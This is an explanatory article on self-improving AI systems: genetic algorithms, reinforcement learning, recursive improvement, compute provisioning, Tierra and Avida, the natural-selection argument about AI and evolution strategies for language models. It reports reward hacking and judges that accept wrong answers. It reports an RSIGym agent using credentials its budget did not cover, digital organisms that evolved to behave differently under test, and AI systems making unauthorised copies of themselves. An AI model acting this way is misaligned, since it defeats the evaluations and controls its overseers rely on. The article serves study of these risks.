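# AI systems that improve themselves by evolution and feedback, and that obtain their own computing resources

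## Genetic algorithms, learning from feedback, and provisioning

A self-improving AI system helps produce better versions of itself. Researchers build such systems in two main ways. In an evolutionary search, a program keeps many versions of something, varies them, and produces the next versions from those that score best. In a feedback loop, a model acts, an evaluator scores the result, and a training procedure uses the score to change the model. Both need a lot of computing power. Some AI agents (language models that run in a loop and can use tools such as a command line) now obtain some of this computing power themselves, for example by spending a research budget or renting servers.

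I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that an "intelligence explosion" might follow once machines could design more capable machines. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces concrete algorithms for self-improvement back to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, described an evolutionary process that would optimise learning procedures along with solutions. In the same decade, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could rewrite and test. Schmidhuber objected that its success depended heavily on the user, who read the output and discarded the rules that led nowhere.

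Most of the current literature is very recent. For *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74% dated from 2026, although their search favoured recent work.

### The genetic algorithm

Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, describes genetic algorithms as programs that mimic biological evolution, either to solve problems or to model evolution itself. To solve a problem, a programmer needs a fitness function, which scores each candidate solution, and a way to encode candidates so that a program can cut and recombine them. Darrell Whitley, in a tutorial on the method, likens the encoded form to a chromosome. It is often a string of bits, but it can also be a symbolic expression or even a computer program, according to a textbook chapter also titled *Genetic Algorithms*.

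A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidates, usually random, and scores each one. Selection then picks parents, and candidates with higher scores are more likely to be picked. Crossover joins part of one parent to part of another to make children, and mutation makes small random changes to them. The children replace the old population, and the cycle repeats.

One generation can be worked out by hand. Suppose each string has six bits and is scored by its number of ones, an exercise that *Clever Algorithms*, a collection of programming recipes, calls OneMax. The score gives the number of correct bits but not their positions. Suppose also that the population is 110010 (three ones), 101110 (four), 010001 (two) and 001000 (one). The average score is then 2.5.

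A common selection method is the tournament, which draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one as a parent. Four tournaments might yield 110010, then 101110 twice, then 010001. The weakest string is never selected, so it leaves no offspring. The algorithm then pairs the parents and cuts each pair at a random place. Crossing 110010 with 101110 after the second bit joins 11 to 1110 to give 111110, and the remaining pieces form 100010. Finally, mutation flips each bit with some small probability. Here it flips the last bit of 111110, giving 111111, the best possible string.

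| Parents | Cut after | Children | After mutation | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110010 and 101110 | second bit | 111110 and 100010 | 111111 and 100010 | 6 and 2 |
| 101110 and 010001 | fourth bit | 101101 and 010010 | no change | 4 and 2 |

The average has risen from 2.5 to 3.5, and most of the rise came from selection, since the four chosen parents already averaged 3.25. Crossover added no ones, but it distributed the existing ones unevenly, so that one child had five and its sibling two. That spread gives the next round of selection differences to act on. Mutation put a one in the sixth place of 111110, which crossover could not have done because both parents had a zero there.

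This example relies on luck. A random flip in 111110 lowers the score five times out of six, and a real run depends on selection to remove the candidates that mutation has made worse. Letting weak candidates win occasionally can also help, because they may carry useful bits that stronger candidates lack. In the starting population, only the low-scoring 010001 had a one in the sixth place.

Nothing in the procedure requires the changes to be random, and in several recent systems a language model writes them.

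### Learning from feedback

Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions followed by high reward more likely. Alan Turing imagined a "child machine" that a teacher would shape by reward and punishment. In the modern form, the learner has a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine the probability of each possible next word.

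The six-bit task can serve again. Let the policy be six probabilities, one for writing a one in each place, all starting at 0.5. The average string then scores 3. The learner writes a string, receives its score R as the reward, and compares it with the average b. A simple rule then updates the probability p of each place, where x is the bit that the learner wrote there and a is a small step size:

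new p = p + a × (R − b) × (x − p)

If the learner writes 110110 and scores 4, one better than average, a step of 0.2 raises the probabilities of a one in the first, second, fourth and fifth places to 0.6 and lowers those for the third and sixth to 0.4. The expected score rises from 3 to 3.2, even though two of the six probabilities have moved the wrong way, because a single score for the whole string doesn't show which bits contributed to it. These errors average out because strings with a one in the third place score a point more on average than strings without it, but this takes many attempts. Training a language model has the same problem on a much larger scale, since one reward may have to cover a long chain of reasoning or hours of work with tools.

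The reward can come from people, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers use people's preferences between answers to update the model's weights. It can also come from an automated check, such as running the model's code against tests or comparing its answer with a known one. Researchers call this a verifiable reward.

A genetic algorithm varies the candidates, which do not learn. A candidate such as 101110 either leaves offspring or disappears. Reinforcement learning usually has one learner, whose behaviour varies because it samples its actions, and training shifts the probabilities of those actions. Tournament selection depends only on which of two candidates scored higher, so it works on anything a program can copy, alter and score, including source code. Policy updates like the one above use the size of the reward and require access to the learner's parameters.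 A third method, the evolution strategy, combines elements of both by adding random noise to a model's parameters and moving them toward the versions that score better.

### Why both depend on the evaluator

The score is the only information either method has about what its designers want. If the scorer in the example had counted the ones in strings of any length, a mutation that lengthened the string would have beaten 111111. Raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose is called specification gaming, or reward hacking.

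Some self-improving systems have learned to pass their tests without getting better at the task. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a robotics experiment in which the evaluator drew a spherical boundary around the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. Over 123 rounds, the loop kept accepting changes that had passed its tests, but the robot never completed the task. The paper also discusses an experiment in which a language model trained against its own judgement of its answers. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy on a hidden answer key stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so using a different model as judge would not have reliably fixed the problem.

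Noise can also make an unbiased evaluator misleading. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analyze a loop that tries 99 changes, none of which improves the system, and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If the candidates are equally good and their scores contain random errors, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a record, the third 1 in 3, and so on. The expected number of accepted "improvements" is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the final score will exceed the first by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, even though the system has not improved.

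A held-out test, made up of tasks that nobody used while the system was improving, corrects for lucky scores. But if the test's grader has the same biases as the judge that guided the improvement, it will repeat the judge's mistakes.

Chen, Wang and Qu rank evaluators by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom. They judge, from a broad survey of the literature, that training on self-generated material works where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code, and deteriorates elsewhere. This is not the result of a controlled comparison, but it fits the cases above.

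### Which parts of an AI system can change

Ren and colleagues represent an agent as a pair consisting of its model's weights and the scaffold around the model. The scaffold, which other researchers call the harness, consists of prompts (the standing instructions), memory, tools and control logic, such as the code that determines when to retry a failed step. Three more parts shape the weights. The training data are the examples or tasks the model learns from, the training settings include the size of each update and the number of steps, and the training code is the program that runs the training.

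The effort a change takes and the reach of its effects depend on which of the five parts a loop may modify. Changing the weights is slow and expensive, and it can affect everything the model does. A change to the data, settings or training code takes effect only through a new training run, so every trial requires at least a partial run. Changes to the harness are quick to make and easy to undo, and a person can read them. Standard reinforcement learning acts on the weights. Evolutionary search can work on any of the five parts, given the resources to score enough candidates.

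The parts also interact. *RSIGym* (2026), by Meng, Du and colleagues, is a research environment where one AI agent tries to improve another system. The agent may revise the data, settings and harness together, because the data and settings determine what the model has learned, and the harness determines how it uses tools and acts in a task.

Some loops also change the evaluator. Rising scores are then hard to interpret, because they could come from either a better system or a more lenient evaluator.

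### Repeated optimisation, self-improvement and recursive improvement

The search for 111111 was only repeated optimisation. It found a better string, but the next search does not use that string, and the rules for selecting, crossing and mutating do not change. Running the search for longer would not alter this. Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, make the same point about the loops now built around language models.

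Self-improvement begins when a system makes lasting changes to itself or its successor. Ren and colleagues distinguish an agent's lasting configuration from its temporary state, such as the text of the current task. An agent that corrects a mistake in its answer has changed only its temporary state. If it also adds a rule against the mistake to its permanent instructions, and the rule helps, it has improved itself.

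Recursive improvement is the stronger case, in which lasting changes also make the system better at producing later ones. Surveys from 2026 disagree on whether the word "recursive" requires this. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any system that helps to modify itself, keeps the modification and continues improving from the revised version. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires that a kept change alter how the next improvement is made, so it counts a search with fixed outer rules only as a precursor. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reserves a separate category for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates.

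A system can rewrite its own method of improvement and make it worse. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) accounts for this by saying that a system achieves a recursive gain if the successor it helped to build needs less work for a further improvement of similar size, or gets a larger improvement from the same input and work. This definition is worth keeping because an experiment can disprove a claim that a system meets it.

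In an ordinary run, the system and its improvement procedure change together, so their effects cannot be separated using the record of the run. In a simple example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, a system in state A gains 0.1 whichever procedure is applied to it, and a system in state B gains 0.8. If the early procedure happens to be applied in state A and the late one in state B, the late procedure will look better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. A swap test avoids this problem by applying both procedures to identical starting systems, with the same budget, and comparing the resulting successors.

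Few researchers directly test whether a system has become better at improving itself. Among 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starts at a matched budget. The other 22 procedures may still have been better, since the census covers only the tests that researchers chose to report. Even a direct comparison may be inconclusive. The developers of a research agent named AIDE² compared a version discovered by their search with one engineered by people, starting both from the same point. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, which the developers reported as inconclusive. Wu and colleagues conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how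 they produce the next ones, but they find no proof so far of self-improvement that accelerates reliably.

### Provisioning

Provisioning means obtaining and setting up what a system needs to run its candidates, training and tests: machines, access to models that run elsewhere, data, credentials such as passwords and access keys, and money. These can partly replace one another. For example, a system needs less money if it has credentials for an account that somebody else pays for.

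Traditionally people do all of this, and the AI system starts from whatever they have set up. Agents can take over more or less of the work, with five degrees of autonomy:

1. Asking a person: the agent states what it needs, and a human decides whether to supply it.
2. Allocating within a cap: people fix the total and the permitted uses, and the agent decides how to divide the sum, for instance between generating data, training and testing.
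3. Buying with someone else's money: the agent chooses what to buy and pays from an account that a person has filled.
4. Earning the money: the agent sells goods or services and pays for its computing out of the proceeds.
5. Taking without permission: the agent uses machines, accounts or credentials that nobody has authorised it to use.

The degrees apply to single acts, and one agent may combine several of them. In one run of RSIGym, an agent with a capped budget also sent requests to models through credentials the budget didn't cover. Autonomy over resources and self-improvement can also occur separately. An agent may rewrite its own harness while a person pays for all its computing, and another may rent a server without ever improving.

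Self-improvement and obtaining computing resources are connected because a system with more computing can test more candidate changes. If its evaluator is noisy, it will also accept more changes that only appear to help. In the calculation by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, a loop that tries 99 useless changes accepts 4.2 of them on average, and one that tries 1,000 accepts 6.5.

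## Tierra and Avida, where programs compete for processor time

A genetic algorithm needs a fitness function, which a person has to write. Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system without one. It held a population of programs that copied themselves inside a computer, and the kinds of program that left more copies than their rivals became common. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that a search with criteria fixed in advance could never be as creative as natural selection, because its organisms would not be free to find their own ways of succeeding.

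*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand stories, compares the fitness function to a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals to get faster ones. A system like Tierra has no such target. Its programs compete for processor time and memory, and those that get enough of both leave descendants.

### Tierra

Each organism in Tierra is a short program built from a set of 32 machine instructions. The organisms share a block of memory, which Ray called the soup, with room for 60,000 instructions. Each has its own virtual processor, and Tierra's operating system runs these processors in turn, each for a small slice of time.

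To reproduce, an organism measures its own length, reserves a block of memory of that size and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then receives its own processor. Copying errors supply the variation, and Ray usually set their rate at one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Bits anywhere in the soup also flipped at a lower background rate, and instructions sometimes executed incorrectly, for example by adding two to a number instead of one.

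Without deaths the soup would soon fill up, so once it is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts to remove organisms. Newborns join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always removes the organism at the top. An organism moves up a place when one of its instructions fails, and it can move down by executing certain difficult instructions correctly. Faulty programs therefore die early, and the others become more likely to die as they age.

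Ray wrote the first organism, called the ancestor, by hand. It was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself, which took 839 steps the first time and 813 each time after. A single ancestor filled the soup with about 375 organisms.

Shorter programs soon appeared, and the best known arose from one flipped bit. Organisms in Tierra find pieces of code by searching for markers, short patterns of zeros and ones. The ancestor had one marker at its end and another, differing by a single bit, at the start of its copying routine. A mutation flipped that bit in the second marker, making the two identical. The mutant therefore located its end at the start of its copying routine, measured its length as 45 instructions, and produced a daughter of that length with no copying routine.

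The daughter could still reproduce if an ancestor was nearby. When it didn't find the missing routine in its own code, it searched the surrounding memory, typically for 200 to 400 instructions in each direction. If it found an ancestor's copying routine there, it ran that routine on its own processor. Ray called such organisms parasites. They did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed with them for space and depended on them to reproduce. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' searches failed, the resulting errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

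Other ways of living followed, each of which exploited or resisted an earlier one.

| Organism | Length of an example | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Ran its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Immune host | 79 | Ran its own routine and kept the 45-instruction parasite from spreading |
| Later parasite | 51 | Got around that immunity |
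| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Also used the processors of parasites to copy itself |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Needed a similar organism next to it |
| Cheater | 27 | Sat between social organisms and intercepted control as it passed |

The hyper-parasites are the most relevant to how programs obtain computing resources. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, that processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasite thus gained processor time that the operating system had assigned to the parasite, through behaviour that nobody had written or rewarded.

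Ray's rules still made parasitism possible, because an organism could read and run code anywhere in the soup, although it could write only to its own blocks of memory. If the operating system had also prevented organisms from running their neighbours' code, the 45-instruction parasite would have left no offspring.

The rule for dividing processor time had as much influence. Ray made each time slice proportional to the organism's length raised to a power k. If k is 0, all organisms get the same slice, so a program half as long as another, which needs roughly half as many steps to copy itself, reproduces about twice as often. If k is 1, the shorter program gets half the time and loses this advantage. If k is above 1, the rule favours long programs. In one run that favoured length, organisms grew to more than 23,000 instructions. At the other extreme, the University of Delaware Messenger, a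 publication of Ray's university, reported an organism of 22 instructions that reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Ray never chose which organisms would survive, but his rule for dividing processor time affected which kinds could survive.

### Avida

Inspired by Tierra, Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown designed the first version of Avida in 1993. Its organisms also copy themselves instruction by instruction, with errors. A mutation can replace, insert or delete instructions. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful because they slow or stop an organism's copying, according to *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*.

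Avida also lets organisms gain processor time by performing computations. As *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains, organisms can read binary numbers from their environment and carry out operations on them. An organism that performs an operation the researcher has chosen to reward runs its code faster, and so reproduces faster. The system therefore combines the two kinds of selection, with the researcher choosing which tasks to reward and the organisms competing to reproduce.

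Richard Lenski, a microbial ecologist, and his colleagues used this arrangement to study how evolution can produce a function too complex to appear in one step. They chose EQU, short for "equals", which compares two binary numbers and writes a one wherever their digits match. Given 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001. A program can compute EQU by combining simpler operations. AND marks the places where both numbers have a one (1000), NOR marks those where neither does (0001), and OR combines these into 1001.

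*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* recounts that the study examined the role of selection for such intermediate steps. When simpler operations also earn processor time, organisms that perform them leave more copies, so later mutations have more useful code to work on.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Researchers can also inspect every mutation in a digital world before it takes effect. In the 2003 feature *Digital Evolution*, Lenski described testing each new mutation and allowing or blocking it based on its effect on fitness, to find out how much neutral and harmful mutations matter in the long run.

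Ofria used a similar method and reported a surprising result in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. They can evolve to withstand mutations or to reproduce faster by performing rewarded tasks, and he wanted to rule out the second effect. He set the system to pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

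Replication rates should then have stopped rising. They stayed level for a while, then began to climb again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. These organisms looked harmless in the test but reproduced faster than their ancestors outside it.

Ofria first drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of appearing slow in the test. Each mutant was also tested only when its mutation occurred, so if it passed by luck, its descendants without new mutations were allowed in too. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking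 replication rates along each line of descent in the main population, instead of relying on the separate test, and removing any organism that was about to out-reproduce its ancestors.

The organisms did not need to intend anything for this to happen. Mutants that were fast everywhere died in the test, and mutants that were fast only outside it survived, so the test selected for sensitivity to being tested. The story is a researcher's recollection and gives no counts of runs or organisms. The editors chose it, along with others, from 90 submissions because it was striking. It shows that such behaviour can evolve in programs far simpler than a language model, but not how often it does. It also shows that making a test more realistic may not be enough to prevent the behaviour.

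### The argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, has applied this kind of reasoning to AI systems themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated, and adds two claims about competition and selfishness. The argument runs as follows:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ in their goals, abilities and constraints.
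2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers or other agents copy, modify and imitate what already exists.
3. Some kinds of agent will spread more than others.
4. Competition between companies and between states will weaken human control over which kinds spread.
5. Where humans do not control it, selection tends to favour selfish agents, meaning agents that behave in ways that increase their own spread, often at the expense of others.

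The most influential agents of the future will therefore probably be selfish. Hendrycks uses the word as one might of a parasite, without implying selfish feelings. In his example, one company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law, and a rival tells its agent never to break it. The first agent has more options and will sometimes do better, so other companies will copy it. Hendrycks also suggests that AI systems might one day allocate computing to create new systems of their choosing, and an agent that controlled more computing could then leave more successors.

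Even a small advantage adds up. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general description of how the average of a trait changes between generations. If successors copy the trait faithfully, it reduces to:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and number of successors ÷ average number of successors

Suppose 10% of agents have the looser rule and each leaves 1.2 successors for every one a strict agent leaves. The covariance is then 0.018 and the average number of successors 1.02, so the share of loose agents rises by about 1.8 percentage points, to 11.8%. If nothing else changes, loose agents become the majority in the thirteenth round, and for software a round could be short.

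Lewontin's three conditions are easy to meet, and meeting them does little to support the argument. Hendrycks's own example is web browsers, which vary, inherit features from earlier versions and spread at different rates. Browsers have evolved quickly, but mostly in directions their users wanted. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claims that humans will lose control of the selection and that uncontrolled selection favours selfishness.

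Tierra supports the second of these claims to a degree. Parasites and cheaters evolved there although nobody had designed them. But cooperation also evolved, after hyper-parasites had driven out the parasites and most of the survivors were close relatives. Copies of one AI agent would be even more closely related, so they might well cooperate with one another, but this evidence gives no reason to expect them to cooperate with people.

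Evolutionary biologists have since taken up the subject. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether people and AI systems could grow so dependent on each other that selection would act on the two as a unit. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, with the AI researcher Luc Steels, published a paper on what they call evolvable AI. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which variation and selection go on without them. The sceptics' blog The NESS (2026) quotes their warning that selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems, a description that fits Tierra and Ofria's organisms.

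### The breeding reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their answer to Hendrycks on a comparison between AI development and dog breeding. Developers decide which AI systems to copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to mate, and breeding did not make dogs more dangerous to their owners. Domestic animals meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wild ones do, yet breeders can select them for docility. Boudry and Friederich therefore treat natural selection as a matter of degree. The more foresight guides the variation and the choice of survivors, the less reason to expect the traits that blind selection produces. They add that AI developers borrow ideas across product lines and redesign systems in large leaps, whereas natural selection works mostly by small changes within a line of descent.

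They argue that selection in a competitive market is not blind, because people still do the choosing. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, which also carry serious risks. The comparison is most reassuring where buyers can recognise a failure, such as an aircraft crash. Hendrycks points out that a product may also spread because it only appears useful.

The results of breeding also depend on what the breeder wants. An essay published by Human Progress grants that people have bred some dogs to be aggressive toward other animals. The reply is therefore that AI systems need not become selfish as long as those who select them want something else and can tell whether they are getting it.

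The second condition is harder to meet. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that such testing can miss rare but catastrophic failures. By the rough figures in the example above, developers would have to find and remove more than one in six of the loosely constrained agents in every round to bring their average number of successors from 1.2 to below one and make them rarer. If developers removed fewer, the agents would still spread, only more slowly. Ofria had complete control over reproduction in his system and tested every mutant, yet for a time he still missed too many of the unwanted ones to stop them spreading.

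Dog breeders have another advantage over AI developers. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the April paper, people have bred animals for traits that do not affect human control over their reproduction. A heavier cow, for example, is no better at escaping from the farm. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more able system may be harder to control. This difference shows only that control could weaken, and better oversight tools might make up for it.

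Boudry and Friederich accept that the reply does not apply once humans no longer control reproduction. They call this "going feral" and agree that superintelligent systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced without supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry reduces the question to what the selection pressures are and who controls reproduction. His disagreement with Müller and colleagues is therefore mainly about how near that point is. Boudry considers the danger overstated. In the April paper, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt to do so, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in a host computer to make unauthorised copies.

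The experiments do not show everything a feral population would require. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying did not result from evolution. Exact copies give selection no variation to act on, which is why Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only a marginal case of natural selection. Ray observed in 1991 that ordinary machine code is so brittle that almost any random change breaks it. He nevertheless confined his organisms to a virtual computer, partly because evolving programs that ran directly on real machines might have been difficult to eradicate. Brittleness offers less protection against an agent that can deliberately edit its own code or instructions, because such an agent can make changes that work and pass them on to its copies.

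Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model. Assessors would have to determine whether the system can copy itself, whether its copies inherit changes, and whether people can still stop the copies that spread best. They would also have to determine who pays for the machines. Tierra's operating system gave each organism a processor at birth, but each copy of an AI agent outside its developer's control would need hardware or model access that somebody provides, or that the agent buys or takes.

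## Evolving a model's weights and training settings

Researchers can also apply evolutionary search to neural networks, where each candidate may have billions of weights. Because they supply the hardware for every candidate, much of the work in this field aims to reduce how much hardware a population needs.

### Population-based training

Poor training settings, also called hyperparameters, can ruin a training run, and the best settings may change during training. One way to find good settings is to train many models in parallel, but this uses computing power on runs that are going badly. Another is to train models one after another and learn from each result, but this takes a long time.

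Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind combined the two in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Many models train at once by ordinary gradient-based learning, each with its own settings. After a certain number of steps, a program compares a model's performance with that of the others. A model that performs worse copies the weights and settings of a better one, changes the copied settings at random, and resumes training. Each model does this without waiting for the rest. The models learn between rounds of selection, unlike the bit strings of a genetic algorithm, and their copies inherit what they have learned.

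A toy example from the paper shows why copying helps. The aim is to maximise Q = 1.2 − (a² + b²), where a and b are a model's two weights. Training can only maximise a substitute, 1.2 − (h₁a² + h₂b²), where h₁ and h₂ are settings. Two models start at a = b = 0.9. The first has the settings (1, 0), so its training shrinks only a, while the second has (0, 1) and shrinks only b. If they train separately, each ends with a score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If instead the second model falls behind, copies the first one's weights when a is near zero, and changes the copied settings from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.2), its training now shrinks b as well, and its score can approach the maximum of 1.2.

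Jaderberg and colleagues reported that the method helped agents learn StarCraft II and Atari games faster and play them better by the end of training. In machine translation, it matched or beat settings that people had heavily tuned. It took no longer than a single training run, although it used more machines. The method automatically moves computing power from weak models to strong ones, but only within a budget the researchers have fixed. The rules for copying and changing settings stay the same throughout.

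### Estimating a gradient from scores

Population-based training still adjusts the weights by following a gradient, which lists how fast the score would rise if each weight increased slightly. An evolution strategy estimates the gradient from scores alone. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the standard estimate, which can be written as:

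g = (1/(Nσ)) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here θ is the current weights and N is the number of noisy copies. For copy i, the program draws random noise εᵢ, one number per weight, usually from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise scale σ sets how far the copies lie from θ. F(θ + σεᵢ) is the score of copy i, Σ sums over all N copies, and g is the estimated gradient.

Take a model with a single weight and the score F(θ) = −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. Let θ = 0, σ = 1 and N = 2, and let the noise be +1 and −1. The copies then have weights of 1 and −1, and they score −4 and −16. The estimate is:

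g = (1/2) × [(−4)(+1) + (−16)(−1)] = 6

The true gradient is −2(θ − 3), which is also 6 at θ = 0. If the step size is 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6. The program then discards both copies and draws new noise. Every score contributes to the direction of the step, whereas a tournament would pick a winning copy.

Pairing +1 with −1 matters because the copy at +1 alone would have given g = −4, which points away from the best weight. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that for any quadratic score such as this one, a pair of opposite copies gives the exact slope along the direction of the noise, however large σ is. The estimate then multiplies that slope by the noise again, so noise of +2 and −2 would have given 24 instead of 6. With bell-curve noise, such errors average out over many pairs.

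Many implementations standardise the scores by subtracting the population's average and dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, −4 and −16 become +1 and −1. The update then depends on how well each copy did relative to the others. An easy or hard batch of questions has no effect because it shifts all the scores together. Ba and colleagues found this step essential for training language models.

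When a model has billions of weights, the gradient estimate is extremely noisy because each copy's single score reflects the changes to all of them at once. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, for a locally linear score with d weights and N pairs of copies, the expected squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. For one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and 30 pairs, the error is therefore about 750 times as long as the gradient. The method can still make progress because the useful parts of successive steps point in roughly the same direction and add up, while the random parts partly cancel.

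### Training without backpropagation

Standard training computes the gradient by backpropagation, which runs the model forward, stores the intermediate results of each layer, and works backward through them to find the effect of every weight. It also keeps the gradient in memory, often with running averages of earlier gradients. An evolution strategy only runs the model forward and scores the result, so it needs little more memory than ordinary use of the model.

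Evolution strategies also need much less communication between machines than backpropagation does. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that machines sharing the work of backpropagation have to exchange and combine gradients, which contain one number per weight. In an evolution strategy, each machine sends only the score of its copy of the model. The others know the random seed that machine used to generate its noise, so they can recreate the noise and compute the same update.

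The score doesn't have to be a smooth function of the weights either. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model that computes entirely in 8-bit integers, for which ordinary gradients are not available. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a conventional model that they trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size, but it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The method can thus use extra computing to produce a better model when data are limited.

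### Full language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution strategies to all the weights of seven language models, each with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using a population of only 30. Researchers had assumed for years that the method would not scale to large models, since earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with only millions of weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that the 2025 work showed populations need not number in the thousands.

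The main task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several answers to each question, rewards those that beat the group's average, and updates the weights by backpropagation. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 points over the untrained models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. On the smallest model, both forms of reinforcement learning reached 0.3% accuracy, while the evolution strategy reached 14.4%. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if a model almost never finds a correct answer, but changing the weights may produce a copy that finds one.

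The same researchers also trained a 7-billion-weight model to give short answers, using a reward that measured only how close an answer's length was to that of a short correct answer. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. The evolution strategy produced no such specification gaming, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it favours weights that still score well after small changes, and that the weights of a model that games the reward usually do not. Even if this hypothesis is right, it would offer no protection against a form of gaming that survives such changes.

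Sarkar and colleagues developed a method called EGGROLL to reduce the computation that larger populations require. Ordinary noise for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix consists of 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL instead draws one column and one row of 4,096 random numbers each and multiplies them to fill the matrix, so each copy needs only 8,192. The computer can run the shared weights once for the whole population and add a small correction for each copy. When the model had billions of weights and the population was large, this made training about a hundred times faster than with ordinary noise.

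Noise of this kind is very restricted, because every row of the noise matrix is a multiple of every other. The update sums over many copies, so it can still change the weight matrix in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the restriction adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate for a matrix of this size. They also construct a score function for which EGGROLL's average update leads away from a maximum. In their tests on language models, less restricted noise did not reliably help, and the noise scale mattered far more. Quadrupling the scale from 0.001 cut the average reward by 70% to 100% in two of the smaller models.

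Sarkar and colleagues tested EGGROLL mainly on RWKV-7, a family of language models that use a fixed amount of memory however long the text is. This leaves room for more copies of the model, so the comparison favours EGGROLL. With EGGROLL, a 7-billion-weight model could produce 8,192 answers in parallel on eight GPUs, compared with 256 with GRPO, and it did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After 12 hours of EGGROLL training on 32 GPUs, a 14-billion-weight model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. GRPO needed too much memory to run at that size. The two methods performed similarly on Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design.

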